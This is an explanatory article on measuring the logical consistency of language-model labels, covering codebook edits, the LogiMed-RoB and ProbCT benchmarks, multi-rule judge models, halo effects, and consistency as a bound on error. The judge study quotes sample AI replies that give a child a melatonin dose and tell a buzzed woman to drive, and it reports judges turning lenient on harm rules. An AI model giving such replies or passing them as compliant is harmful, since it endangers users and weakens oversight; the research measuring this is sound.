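Survey statisticians faced this problem long before language models, because people fill in questionnaires with impossible combinations, such as a married five-year-old. The classic method comes from Fellegi and Holt's *A Systematic Approach to Automatic Edit and Imputation* (1976). They wrote each rule as an *edit*, a combination of answers that cannot be right. Two of the incident constraints look like this as edits:

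- **Edit A:** severity is "serious" and reportable is "no".
- **Edit B:** severity is "none" or "minor" and priority is "high".

Now suppose that a model labels an incident "no" for reportable and "high" for priority. If severity is "serious", the labels match edit A. If it is "none" or "minor", they match edit B. No severity label is left, so the two edits together imply a third:

- **Implied edit:** reportable is "no" and priority is "high".

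The general method is to pick one indicator, find edits that together rule out all of its labels, and combine their conditions on the other indicators. Here it produces a link between reportable and priority, which do not appear together in any codebook rule.

When the severity label is missing, perhaps because the program couldn't parse it, the implied edit can still detect a contradiction between the other two labels. It also prevents a bad repair. The labels "serious", "no" and "high" match edit A, but changing severity to "minor" only makes them match edit B instead. The implied edit shows that either reportable or priority has to change.

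With four indicators, the company could list all 36 combinations and mark the five allowed ones. Thirty yes-or-no indicators have more than a billion combinations, so a list of edits is the only practical option.

### Counting violations

Suppose the rule is that serious incidents are reportable, and a model labels 20 of 1,000 incidents as serious but labels 5 of those 20 as not reportable. Its labels break the rule for 0.5% of all incidents, but for 25% of the incidents it labeled serious. The rule doesn't apply to the other 980, so the 0.5% figure mainly reflects how rare serious incidents are.

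*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a survey by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), describes the conditional rate as the usual measure in research on contradictory answers. This rate counts a constraint only where the constraint's condition holds.

Even the conditional rate depends on the direction of the rule. "Serious implies reportable" is logically the same as "not reportable implies not serious". If the model labeled 900 incidents as not reportable, the same five violations are 0.6% of the cases where the second version applies. It is therefore best to report the number of violations, the number of cases and the direction of the rule.

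Comparing the number of violations with chance is useful here, as it is with kappa. If the model had assigned the 900 "not reportable" labels without regard to severity, about 18 of the 20 serious incidents would have broken the rule. The actual number was five, which is far better than chance but still bad for a legal duty. A low count means little if the model rarely labels anything "serious", because a model that never uses that label cannot break the rule.

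### Contradictions and coherent mistakes

If the constraints are right, a contradiction proves that at least one label is wrong, but not which one. So if 3% of records contain a contradiction, at least 3% contain an error. The true share may be higher, because records without contradictions can also contain wrong labels.

The more coherent of two sets of labels can be the less accurate one. Suppose a two-day outage affects three people and injures nobody, and the right labels are "yes" for harm, "minor", "yes" for reportable and "medium". If a model's output is "no", "none", "no" and "low", the labels are coherent but all four are wrong. An output of "no", "minor", "yes" and "medium" contradicts itself, but only the first label is wrong.

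### LogiMed-RoB

Before reviewers combine the results of clinical trials, they judge how likely each result is to be biased. A tool from Cochrane (2019), an organization that publishes reviews of medical evidence, breaks this judgment into linked labels. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, used the tool to build LogiMed-RoB, a test of whether models give labels that fit together. It appeared in September 2026. The relevant part covers 626 assessments from 201 trials, and each has three levels:

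1. The model answers 22 signaling questions, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting. The options run from "yes" to "no", with "no information" and "not applicable" as well. Ten of the questions have skip rules that count toward the results.
2. It labels the risk of bias as "low", "some concerns" or "high" in each of five domains: randomization, departures from the intended treatment, missing data, measurement of the outcome and selective reporting.
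3. It gives the trial result an overall label, which should equal the worst domain label.

The model answers a domain's signaling questions and labels that domain in the same response. It then receives the five domain labels in a separate prompt and assigns the overall label.

Huang and colleagues define a measure for each level and one for the whole chain:

- *Atomic consistency* is the share of conditional questions that the model marks "not applicable" exactly when its own earlier answers require it.
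- *Domain consistency* is the share of domain labels that match the label a program derives from the model's answers, using a fixed decision map.
- *Aggregation consistency* is the share of overall labels that equal the worst domain label.
- *End-to-end consistency* is the share of assessments with no violation at any level.

None of these measures uses the experts' labels. An assessment can pass all of them and be wrong throughout.

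Ten models answered every question once at temperature zero. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Atomic | Domain | Aggregation | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 87.6% | 99.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9% | 83.9% | 94.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 79.2% | 100% | 29.9% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3% | 78.7% | 96.2% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 18.9% |
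| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 60.1% | 100% | 0.0% |

Aggregation is easy because the model only has to pick the worst of five labels in its context. The percentages probably understate what today's best models can do, because all ten models tested are older.

### How 98.88% becomes 45.13%

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the skip rules on 98.88% of questions, but only 45.13% of its assessments were fully consistent. To count as fully consistent, an assessment had to pass 16 checks: ten skip rules, five domain labels and one overall label.

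If violations of the ten skip rules were independent and equally common, the share of assessments without any would be 0.9888¹⁰, or about 89.4%. The measured share was 88.99%. For the domain labels, the five separate rates multiply to:

0.9513 × 0.5848 × 0.8791 × 0.9747 × 0.9910 ≈ 0.472

The measured share with all five domain labels consistent was 46.75%, again very close.

Huang and colleagues call this an error compounding effect, but most of the loss comes from the second domain, departures from the intended treatment, where the model's label matched its answers only 58.48% of the time. Without that factor, the product would be about 81%, so the small failures in the other four domains account for about 19 points.

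The steps are also not independent. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned usable output for 554 assessments. The percentages imply that 259 of these had five consistent domain labels and that 250 passed every check. If failures at different levels were unrelated, about 29 of the 259 would have failed another check, but only 9 did.

Multiplying an average rate by itself can overestimate how often a model follows every rule when some rules are much harder than others. Suppose a model always follows one rule and follows another half the time. It follows both rules only 50% of the time, but squaring its 75% average gives 56%. This may be why Llama 3.3 70B did even worse than its average suggests. Raising its atomic rate of 68.18% to the tenth power gives an expected 2.2% of assessments that follow every skip rule, but none did.

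The ranking at the top is less certain than it appears because Huang and colleagues excluded assessments without valid output, 72 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and one for Gemini 3 Flash. If they had counted missing assessments as failures, the two models would be at 39.9% and 38.3%, respectively.

### When the rule itself is in doubt

A model may have a low domain rate because it doesn't know the rules, rather than because it fails to apply them. Huang and colleagues' published prompts include the skip conditions but not the decision maps for the domains, so models had to recall the maps from training. The water company would put its rules in the prompt, which should help, although a model's judgments can shift when a prompt contains several rules.

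A bigger problem is that some of the published violations are not violations under Cochrane's own rules. In one example from the second domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment, that this had caused no departures from the plan, and that the analysis was appropriate, and it labeled the risk "low". Huang and colleagues count this as a contradiction because their map gives "some concerns" for these answers, but Cochrane's official guidance gives "low".

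If the scoring program uses the same map as the example, the 58.48% and the end-to-end rate are both too low. The effect could be large, since patients usually know whether they had surgery or therapy, and many trials would produce the same answers. However, there is some evidence for the benchmark's map, since in this domain labels derived from it matched the experts 67.5% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 56.1% for the model's direct labels. The experts may often have been stricter than the official default.

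In another example, the model labeled four domains "some concerns" and the overall result "high". Huang and colleagues count this as a failure to take the worst label. But the Cochrane handbook chapter *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) allows "high" when concerns in several domains substantially lower confidence in the result. This exception matters little for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had only two aggregation failures, but it could matter more for Gemini 3 Flash, which had 36.

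The published example of a broken skip rule has a different flaw: the benchmark offered an answer that the official tool does not permit. The model answered "no information" when asked for evidence that missing data had not biased the result, then went on to a question that applies only after a "no" or "probably no". The official short version of the tool, Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019), *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, does not allow "no information" as an answer to the first question. The model did break the rule in its prompt, but with the official options it would have had to choose an answer that made the next question clearly applicable or clearly inapplicable.

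Cochrane also lets reviewers override the domain and overall labels that its rules propose, if they justify the change. When a rule has legitimate exceptions, a violation can still flag a case for a person to check, but it doesn't prove an error. Before the water company counts violations of "serious implies reportable", it should check that the regulator grants no exemptions.

LogiMed-RoB also shows that consistent labels can still be inaccurate. If a program derives every domain label from the model's answers, the labels always match the answers. But for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the derived labels agreed with the experts 70.8% of the time, only slightly more often than the labels the model assigned directly (67.9%).

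Huang and colleagues also report that exactly one of the direct and derived labels was right in 29% of this model's domain judgments. That can only happen when the two labels differ, and they differed in only 12% of judgments, so the two results can't both describe the same labels.

### Contradictory beliefs

Earlier researchers looked for contradictions in what models appear to believe about the world. Cheng and colleagues give the example of Macaw, a question-answering model that agreed that a sparrow is a bird and that birds have feet, but denied that a sparrow has feet. Llama 2 70B agreed that an albatross is an organism and also that it is not. BeliefBank (2021) stored a model's answers and checked them against hand-written implications, while ConCoRD (2022) used an entailment model to find conflicting answers. Both systems then searched for a better set of answers.

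Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, test for similar contradictions without asking the model any questions. Their test suite, ProbCT, reads the probability of the last word in sentences such as "A Golden Retriever is a dog". It covers four kinds of relation:

- **Negation:** exactly one of "is a dog" and "is not a dog" should hold.
- **Implication:** if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal.
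- **Transitivity:** if a golden retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, a golden retriever is a mammal.
- **Exclusivity:** exactly one of two rival statements should hold, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany".

A correct word can have a low probability because many other words would also fit. Richardson and colleagues therefore multiply each word's odds by an estimate of the number of plausible continuations. If there are 50, a word's probability rises from 1% to about 34%, which they interpret as the chance that the model accepts the statement.

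They then treat the statements as independent and add up the probabilities of all the combinations that satisfy the rule. For an implication, only a true premise with a false conclusion breaks the rule, so the score is:

1 − P(premise) × (1 − P(conclusion))

If every statement had a probability of one half, this score would be 0.75, because three of the four combinations satisfy the rule. The corresponding baselines are 0.875 for transitivity and 0.5 for negation and exclusivity. A model passes an example if it scores above the baseline.

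The researchers ran ProbCT on 12 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the share of examples that the smallest and largest models in each family passed.

| Model | Transitivity | Implication | Negation | Exclusivity, kinds of thing | Exclusivity, places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 81.0% | 79.7% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 18.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4% | 45.2% | 19.2% | 54.7% | 23.8% |
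| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.7% | 68.7% | 23.1% | 64.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2% | 50.0% | 22.7% | 60.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 76.4% | 82.8% | 17.2% | 58.2% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56.4% | 64.1% | 20.9% | 65.9% | 12.6% |

The models may have scored low on negation and exclusivity without contradicting themselves. A model passes these tests only when it gives one statement a probability above one half and the other a probability below it. A model that gives both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" a probability of 10% fails because it doesn't accept the true statement. An ordinary exclusion rule would allow this, since it only forbids accepting both.

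Surprisingly, larger models did worse on implication in every family. Richardson and colleagues traced this to the probabilities of the premise and the conclusion. The conclusion ("mammal") was on average 17 points more probable than the premise ("dog") in the smallest Gemma model, but 24 points less probable in the largest. They caution against concluding that larger models reason worse. A likely explanation is that people who write "A Golden Retriever is a" usually continue with "dog", and larger models are better at predicting what people write.

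Like the labeler that never uses "serious", a model can also satisfy an implication by giving its premise a low probability. If the model assigns 0.9 to "dog" and 0.7 to "mammal", it scores 0.73 and fails the implication test. If it assigns 0.2 and 0.1, it scores 0.82 and passes, even though "mammal" is still less probable than "dog".

All 12 models were pre-trained and were completing sentences about general knowledge, not following a codebook, so the results are weak evidence about how often a current model would contradict itself when labeling an incident.

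## Asking for labels together or one at a time

The water company can ask for all four labels in one request or send a separate request for each. In one response, the model writes the labels in order, and each label becomes part of the text that the next one continues. In a separate request, the model sees the record and one question but none of its other answers. For harm (h) and severity (s), with x standing for the prompt, the chance of a given pair of labels is:

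- same call: P(h | x) × P(s | x, h)
- separate calls: P(h | x) × P(s | x)

The severity label depends on the harm label only in the same-call formula.

### A carried error or a contradiction

Suppose a five-minute outage injures one person, so the right labels are "yes", "serious", "yes" and "high", and the model overlooks the injury 10% of the time. If it overlooks the injury while answering all four questions in one response, it writes "no" for harm and then "none", "no" and "low" to match, so all four labels are wrong but break no constraint.

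If the company instead sends four separate requests, and the model has an independent 10% chance of overlooking the injury in each, all four labels are right for only 66% of such incidents, compared with 90% for the single response. About 34% get contradictory labels, such as "yes" for harm and "none" for severity.

Each label is wrong 10% of the time under either procedure. The single response concentrates the errors in fewer records, where checking the constraints can't detect them. Separate calls spread the errors over more records, but a program can flag nearly all of those records. Real calls are less independent than assumed here, because the same model reads the same record each time and may misread it in the same way.

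Separate calls can contradict each other even if the model's probabilities are consistent. Suppose the model gives the severity of the pump incident a 40% chance of being "none", 35% "minor" and 25% "serious". The chance of harm is then 60%. With greedy decoding, separate calls return "yes" for harm and "none" for severity, since each is the most probable answer to its question.

When the model assigns both labels in one response, the order of the questions determines its answers. If harm comes first, the model writes "yes" and then "minor", which has a probability of 0.35/0.60, or 58%, after "yes". If severity comes first, it writes "none" and then "no". Each pair is coherent, but only the first indicates that someone suffered harm.

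### One label after another

*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examined the token probabilities of Llama 3 models as they listed all the labels for a text, such as the emotions in a tweet. The models chose one label at a time. Larger and fine-tuned models usually gave nearly all the probability to the label they were about to write, then nearly all of it to the next label, which often had almost none a step earlier.

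The probabilities at the first step often don't predict which label comes next. When a model went on to name another emotion in a tweet, it skipped the label that had ranked second at the first step 48% to 69% of the time, depending on the model. In most of those cases, it never wrote that label. The second label was also less accurate than the first on average.

This is partly because the probabilities sum to one, so a model can't give both "anger" and "sadness" a probability near 100%, even if both clearly apply. There is also evidence that the later labels were not yet determined when a model wrote the first one. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict a model's labels from its internal state at that point. For Llama 3 70B Instruct on one set of emotions, the classifier's F1 score was 0.86 for all labels but 0.44 for those after the first.

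The incident form requires the model to answer for every indicator, but the model's probabilities need the same caution. If it has just written "no" for harm, a 99% probability for "none" may only mean that "none" fits with "no". It doesn't show that the model is 99% sure the outage was harmless.

### Fifty-seven rules at once

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem et al., November 2026) compared the two procedures on a much longer list of indicators. A judge model (a language model that assesses another model's output) read a user's message and an AI's reply, then answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked whether the reply broke a rule.

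The 57 rules came from a simplified version of OpenAI's model spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave. They range from "Do not lie" to "Be warm". The researchers used 500 exchanges and six judges: Olmo-3-32B, Gemma-4-31B, GPT-OSS-120B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. They repeated every call five times at temperature 1 and averaged the results.

To define *multi-rule inconsistency*, they count "yes" as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. A judge is inconsistent on an exchange s if:

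Y_C(s) ≠ max Y_c(s)

Y_C(s) is the judge's verdict on whether the exchange breaks the ruleset C when the judge is given all the rules at once. Y_c(s) is its verdict on a single rule c in a separate call, and the maximum is taken over all the rules. Breaking one rule breaks the ruleset. If the judge finds no broken rule but is unsure about at least one, its verdict on the ruleset should also be unsure.

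In one exchange, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old. The AI gave a dose and said it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it judged only the rule against regulated advice, but found no violations when it judged all 57 rules together.

The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of exchanges when given two randomly chosen rules, and on 40% to 80% when given all 57. They were almost always more lenient when they were given the full list. Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate in the two settings. Many of the largest shifts were on rules about style, but the judges also became more lenient on some rules that OpenAI ranks above all others, such as trying to prevent imminent real-world harm.

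Part of the growth with the number of rules comes from taking the maximum, which is "yes" if any call returns "yes". If a judge wrongly reported a violation in 1% of separate calls, it would do so at least once in 57 calls for 44% of exchanges. The rule-by-rule comparison is better evidence that the judgments themselves changed, because it doesn't involve a maximum.

### Why aggregation is not the cause

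A judge could label every rule the same way in both settings but combine the labels badly. To rule this out, Liao and colleagues used a prompt that made the judge write a label for each rule before its overall verdict. The verdict almost always equaled the maximum of the labels from the same call, so the judges combined them correctly. Models also had little trouble with this kind of step in the trial assessments. The conflict with the separate calls must therefore come from the labels for individual rules.

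The near-perfect match doesn't prove that a judge reasoned from the rules to the verdict, because an overall impression may have determined the labels, which would produce the same match. In the summary of Claude Haiku 5.5's reasoning on the melatonin case, the conclusion that there are no major violations comes before the labels for the 57 rules, most of which are "no".

### Error or sound interpretation?

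Lawyers expect a rule's meaning to depend on its context. Two principles of statutory interpretation are that a "text must be construed as a whole" and that its provisions should be read as compatible. A judge model that does not mark a long answer as violating "Be concise" because another rule requires thoroughness might be applying the rule sensibly.

Liao and colleagues accept that such readings can be appropriate, but they argue that the law handles interactions between rules explicitly, for example through the constitutional clause that puts US federal law above state law. A judge model handles them implicitly, and a rule that its designers meant to be absolute can become one consideration among many. Liao and colleagues overstate how much legal texts settle, since courts often have to reconcile provisions themselves. But courts publish reasons that others can challenge, whereas a "no"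 in a list of 57 labels comes with no explanation.

The published reasoning also shows little sign of careful reading in context. In another exchange, a woman who felt "a bit buzzed" asked whether she should take over driving from her drunker husband, and the AI told her to. When GPT-OSS-120B judged only the rule against encouraging illicit behavior, it considered whether she might be over the legal limit and found a violation. When given the full list, it dismissed the rule with "It's encouraging safe behavior. Not violating." In both this case and the melatonin case, the published reasoning didn't cite another rule that might have excused the reply. These look more like cursory checks than attempts to reconcile the rules, but two examples chosen by the researchers can't establish the usual cause.

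The study has no reference labels, so it can't show whether the more lenient labels are more or less accurate. They could be more accurate. For example, a judge asked only whether a reply violates "Be creative" may wrongly mark a plain answer to a simple question as a violation, and seeing the other rules could correct that mistake.

For the incident codebook, it helps to check whether a written rule connects the indicators. The reportable rule mentions serious incidents, so a separate call about reporting has to include the definition of "serious". Liao and colleagues likewise included any rule that the tested rule referred to. But no rule makes harm depend on priority, so if adding the priority question changes the harm label, the change has no basis in the codebook.

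### Three remedies

Liao and colleagues tested three prompts. One simply asked for an overall verdict, one encouraged the judge to go through every rule, and one forced it to. Compared with the other two, the third prompt reduced inconsistency for Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna but increased it for Muse-Glimmer and Claude Haiku 5.5.

Training Gemma with reinforcement learning worked better. The researchers rewarded overall verdicts that matched the ones implied by the original model's separate calls, and the inconsistency rate on held-out exchanges fell from 0.709 to 0.375. The trained model changed 36.4% of its overall verdicts but only 3.7% of its separate-call labels. Its reasoning about the full ruleset also grew from an average of about 1,600 tokens to about 2,200.

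Liao and colleagues say that it would be equally valid to train the separate labels to match the overall verdict instead. The lower rate therefore shows that the two procedures agree more often, but not that the labels are more accurate.

*Rewriting the rules* can make judgments more consistent without changing the judge. In RuleForge, one agent revises the rules to make them less ambiguous while another looks for exchanges on which the judges still disagree. The researchers used Gemma for every role and kept the best two rulesets from ten runs. On new exchanges, these rulesets changed 17.8% and 21.4% of cases from inconsistent to consistent, and about 4% from consistent to inconsistent.

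Both rewritten rulesets gained general rules about which rules take priority and when exceptions apply. Liao and colleagues also included such general rules in every separate call. Some of the improvement may therefore come from giving the separate calls context they had lacked.

An explicit ranking doesn't always reduce inconsistency. When the researchers restored the five levels of authority from OpenAI's original document, inconsistency fell for three judges, rose for two and did not change significantly for Olmo. Every judge was still inconsistent on more than 20% of exchanges under a looser measure that ignored missed violations of any rule below the top level.

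### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression, or their opinion of one quality, influences how they rate other qualities. Psychologists have documented it in people since at least 1920. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) cite the risk of halo effects in *Autorubric* as a reason their software for grading with language models uses a separate call for each criterion.

Halo can create false findings about how indicators are related. Suppose two unrelated yes-or-no indicators each apply to half of all incidents. If a model copies the first indicator's label to the second in 20% of records and labels everything else correctly, the labels will have a correlation of 0.2. Halo is harder to detect between harm and severity because the codebook requires those labels to go together.

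Models may be less prone to halo than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo as the correlation remaining between a rater's scores for different traits of an essay after statistical adjustment. When people and models used the same scoring form, the models' median correlation was 0.19 on one set of essays, against 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters, and 0.37 on another set, against 0.53 and 0.59. No model exceeded the more halo-prone person on either set. The paper also reports an average of 0.264 across twelve models, with a range of 0.15 to 0.49. That average is higher than a human baseline of 0.148, but the people in the baseline used a different scoring form from the models.

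Adding criteria to a request can change a label even without a general halo effect. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by comparing separate with joint labels and smaller with larger sets of criteria, changing the order of the criteria, and adding irrelevant ones from other conversations.

On about 50 medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, Qwen3-32B's separate and joint labels matched for 89% of individual criteria, but the full set of labels matched for only 36% of conversations. Random variation explains little of this, since repeated evaluations gave the same result at least 98% of the time for every model. Joint scoring was sometimes more lenient and sometimes stricter. In one published example, it raised one score from 3 to 4 and lowered another from 3 to 2.

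Some of the influence came from what the model had already written. When Qwen3-14B analyzed the second criterion in a list, about 17% of its attention went to its own analysis of the first. Training the models to reason about each criterion in a joint response as they would in a separate call reduced this share to about 5%.

The training made labels more consistent but not always better. For Qwen3-8B, the share of science answers on which all separate and joint scores matched rose from 22% to 59%. But on the medical conversations, the agreement between its joint labels and GPT-4.1's labels fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. Its separate labels had agreed with GPT-4.1's only 72.9% of the time before training, and the training moved the joint labels toward these weaker matches.

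### Which procedure is more accurate?

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a large advantage for separate calls when models judged whether responses met individual criteria, such as a required format or length. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Model | Reasons first? | All criteria in one call | One criterion per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 70% | 82% |
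| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 61% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | yes | 70% | 77% |

The test probably exaggerates this advantage, because two steps in its construction favor separate calls. The researchers first had four models judge all the criteria for each response in a single call, and discarded the criteria on which all four agreed. This left only cases that had caused trouble for joint judging. The models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time, and where they now agreed, their answer became the reference label for the easier part of the test.

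Another experiment avoids this problem by measuring agreement between judges instead of accuracy. Three models scored how well the same set of responses followed instructions. Their scores ranged from 55% to 80% when they judged all criteria together without reasoning, and from 62% to 74% when they judged each criterion separately and reasoned first. Because both conditions changed at once, the narrower range can't be attributed to separate calls alone.

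*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite in November. Twelve models compared pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. When the models had to explain their verdicts, asking about each criterion in a separate call lowered their agreement with human preferences by an average of 3.0 points of macro-F1, a score that gives every possible verdict equal weight. Without explanations, the loss was 0.2 points.

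The human raters in this study had judged all five criteria for a pair of answers together. If a halo effect influenced their choices, joint calls would reproduce those choices better without being more accurate. The studies also differ in how closely their criteria are related, since whether a text has the right length has little to do with its tone, but its overall quality depends on its truthfulness. Separate calls seem most promising for indicators that a coder could apply without knowing the others.

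### Splitting the task into yes-or-no questions

A company can also ask about each label instead of each indicator. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Polish texts with 24 labels for emotion and tone. A model either returned all 24 labels in one structured response or answered 24 separate yes-or-no questions.

| Model and training | One response | Yes-or-no questions |
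|---|---|---|
| PLLuM-8B, trained on all labels | 0.812 | 0.801 |
| Gemma 3 1B, trained on all labels | 0.712 | 0.722 |
| Gemma 3 1B, tested on a label left out of training | 0.299 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 3 1B, no training for the task | 0.250 | 0.363 |

The scores are macro-averaged F1. Splitting the task helped the untrained model but made little difference after training. Langner and colleagues attribute this difference to the untrained model's errors in producing structured output. A larger model that handles the format well may gain nothing from splitting. The reference labels came from another model, DeepSeek-V3, which labeled all 24 categories in one response.

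Ma and colleagues found that asking Llama 3 70B Instruct about one label at a time, rather than having it list its labels, raised its F1 score from 0.39 to 0.43 on emotions but lowered it from 0.59 to 0.51 on moral values.

The incident form shows a drawback of splitting indicators whose labels exclude each other. Severity and priority would each need three questions, so the four indicators would become eight. Only five of the 256 possible combinations of answers are allowed. A model could answer "yes" to both "Is it minor?" and "Is it serious?", which is impossible when it has to choose one severity label.

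Asking questions separately doesn't have to multiply the cost by the number of questions, because a server can store its work on the text that several prompts begin with and reuse it. This works well only if the codebook and the record come before the question. In tests by Langner and colleagues, yes-or-no questions were faster than a single structured response for short texts, partly because each answer was a single token. The advantage shrank for longer texts, possibly because they filled the server's storage. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also reports that sending one request per criterion raises cost far less than it raises the number of requests.

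Stored text also makes a single combined request cheaper. Suppose the codebook has 2,000 tokens, the record has 100, and stored text costs a tenth of the normal price. If the server has already stored the codebook, reading the prompt once for all four labels costs as much as 300 new tokens. With separate requests, the first also costs 300, and the other three cost 210 each because the record is now stored too, for a total of 930. Reading the prompts for separate requests therefore costs about three times as much as for the combined request, compared with four times as much without storage.

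## What consistency shows about correctness

Checking whether a model's labels are consistent takes only two calls to the model, but checking whether they are correct takes reference labels, usually from experts. A consistency check can prove that some labels are wrong, but it can't show that the labels are correct, because they may all be wrong and still be consistent.

### A minimum error rate

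Suppose the water company labels 1,000 incidents twice, first with durations in hours and then in minutes, and 200 of the severity labels differ. If each incident has exactly one correct severity, at least one label in each differing pair is wrong. The 2,000 labels therefore contain at least 200 errors, or 10%. In general, if two sets of labels have error rates e₁ and e₂ and differ on a share d of records:

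e₁ + e₂ ≥ d, so (e₁ + e₂)/2 ≥ d/2

The bound applies to the average across the two sets. One set could be perfect and the other wrong on 20% of incidents, and comparing them can't show which set is correct. With more than two versions, the number of correct labels for a record can't exceed the count of its most common label. If five rewordings give "minor" three times and "serious" twice, at least two of the five labels are wrong.

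The true error rate can be much higher than the minimum. For a yes-or-no indicator, the exact relation is:

average error rate = d/2 + share of records that both sets get wrong

Comparing the two sets measures only the first term. A model that labels every incident "minor" never contradicts itself, so the comparison gives a minimum error rate of zero. But if 30% of the incidents are not minor, the model's actual error rate is 30%.

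The derivation fails where the codebook leaves a case open. The pump incident is "minor" or "serious" depending on the meaning of "widespread", so two different labels may not include a mistake. If half of the 200 differing pairs involve incidents like this, only the other 100 must contain an error, and the minimum error rate falls to 5%. If an expert assigned a reference label to every open case, the derivation would hold again, because two different labels can't both match one reference. But some of the "errors" would then be labels that differ from one expert's reading of a vague word.

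### Consistency and accuracy across models

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025), an NVIDIA study, measured consistency and accuracy in nine open models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 questions with up to ten options each, it varied the prompt, the order of the options and the random seed. The consistency rate is the share of matching pairs among answers to the same question. The table shows results for five seeds at temperature 0.7, with the minimum error rate implied by the d/2 bound.

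| Model | Consistency | Minimum error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 83.3% | 8.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 86.9% | 6.6% | 36.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.8% | 12.6% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.8% | 10.1% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.4% | 22.8% | 54.9% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 92.5% | 3.8% | 55.4% |

Qwen 2 7B was the most consistent of the nine models but the second least accurate. Its answers still depended heavily on the prompt's wording, and its consistency across ten prompts was only 49.1%.

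Consistency across prompts was a better guide to accuracy than consistency across seeds. The nine models rank in almost the same order by accuracy as by consistency across prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship). For consistency across seeds, the correlation is 0.33, or 0.71 without Qwen 2 7B. Nine models from 2024 are a small sample, but the difference makes sense because repeating a question exposes only random variation, while rewording it can also expose a dependence on irrelevant details.

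Even when consistency and accuracy are well correlated, two models with similar consistency can differ widely in accuracy. When Nalbandyan and colleagues reordered the answer options, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both had a consistency of about 76%, but Llama 3.1's accuracy was 9.5 percentage points higher.

### Forecasts that must add up

Forecasters can't check their answers until the events have happened, so researchers have tried using consistency as an earlier test. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, that it would not. The two probabilities should sum to one, but the sum was off by more than 0.2 in 52.6% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 10.9% for GPT-4.

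The d/2 argument for labels also applies to probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 0.5 probability that the water company will have a serious incident next year and a 0.6 probability that it will not. The true probabilities sum to 1 and the forecasts sum to 1.1, so the errors in the two forecasts total at least 0.1, an average of at least 0.05 per forecast.

A bettor could profit from the contradiction. If the model's forecasts were used as prices, a ticket that pays $1 if there is a serious incident would sell for 50 cents, and one that pays $1 if there is none would sell for 60 cents. Someone who sold both would collect $1.10 and pay out $1, whatever happened. Any pair of forecasts that adds up to 1 would remove this guaranteed profit, whether 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.01 and 0.99, so consistency alone can't show which pair is most accurate.

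*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) scores violations of ten consistency rules by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. It compares these scores with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). One rule requires the probability of A, times the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both. Violations of this rule correlated with worse Brier scores at 0.92 on prediction-market questions and 0.71 on questions drawn from news articles. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

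Consistency and accuracy are correlated partly because stronger models do better in general. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. Violations of all ten rules combined correlated with Brier scores at 0.62 and 0.49, or at 0.85 and 0.66 with a second way of measuring violations. When the researchers adjusted one model's forecasts to satisfy particular rules, accuracy did not reliably improve. They also point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% satisfies several of the rules.

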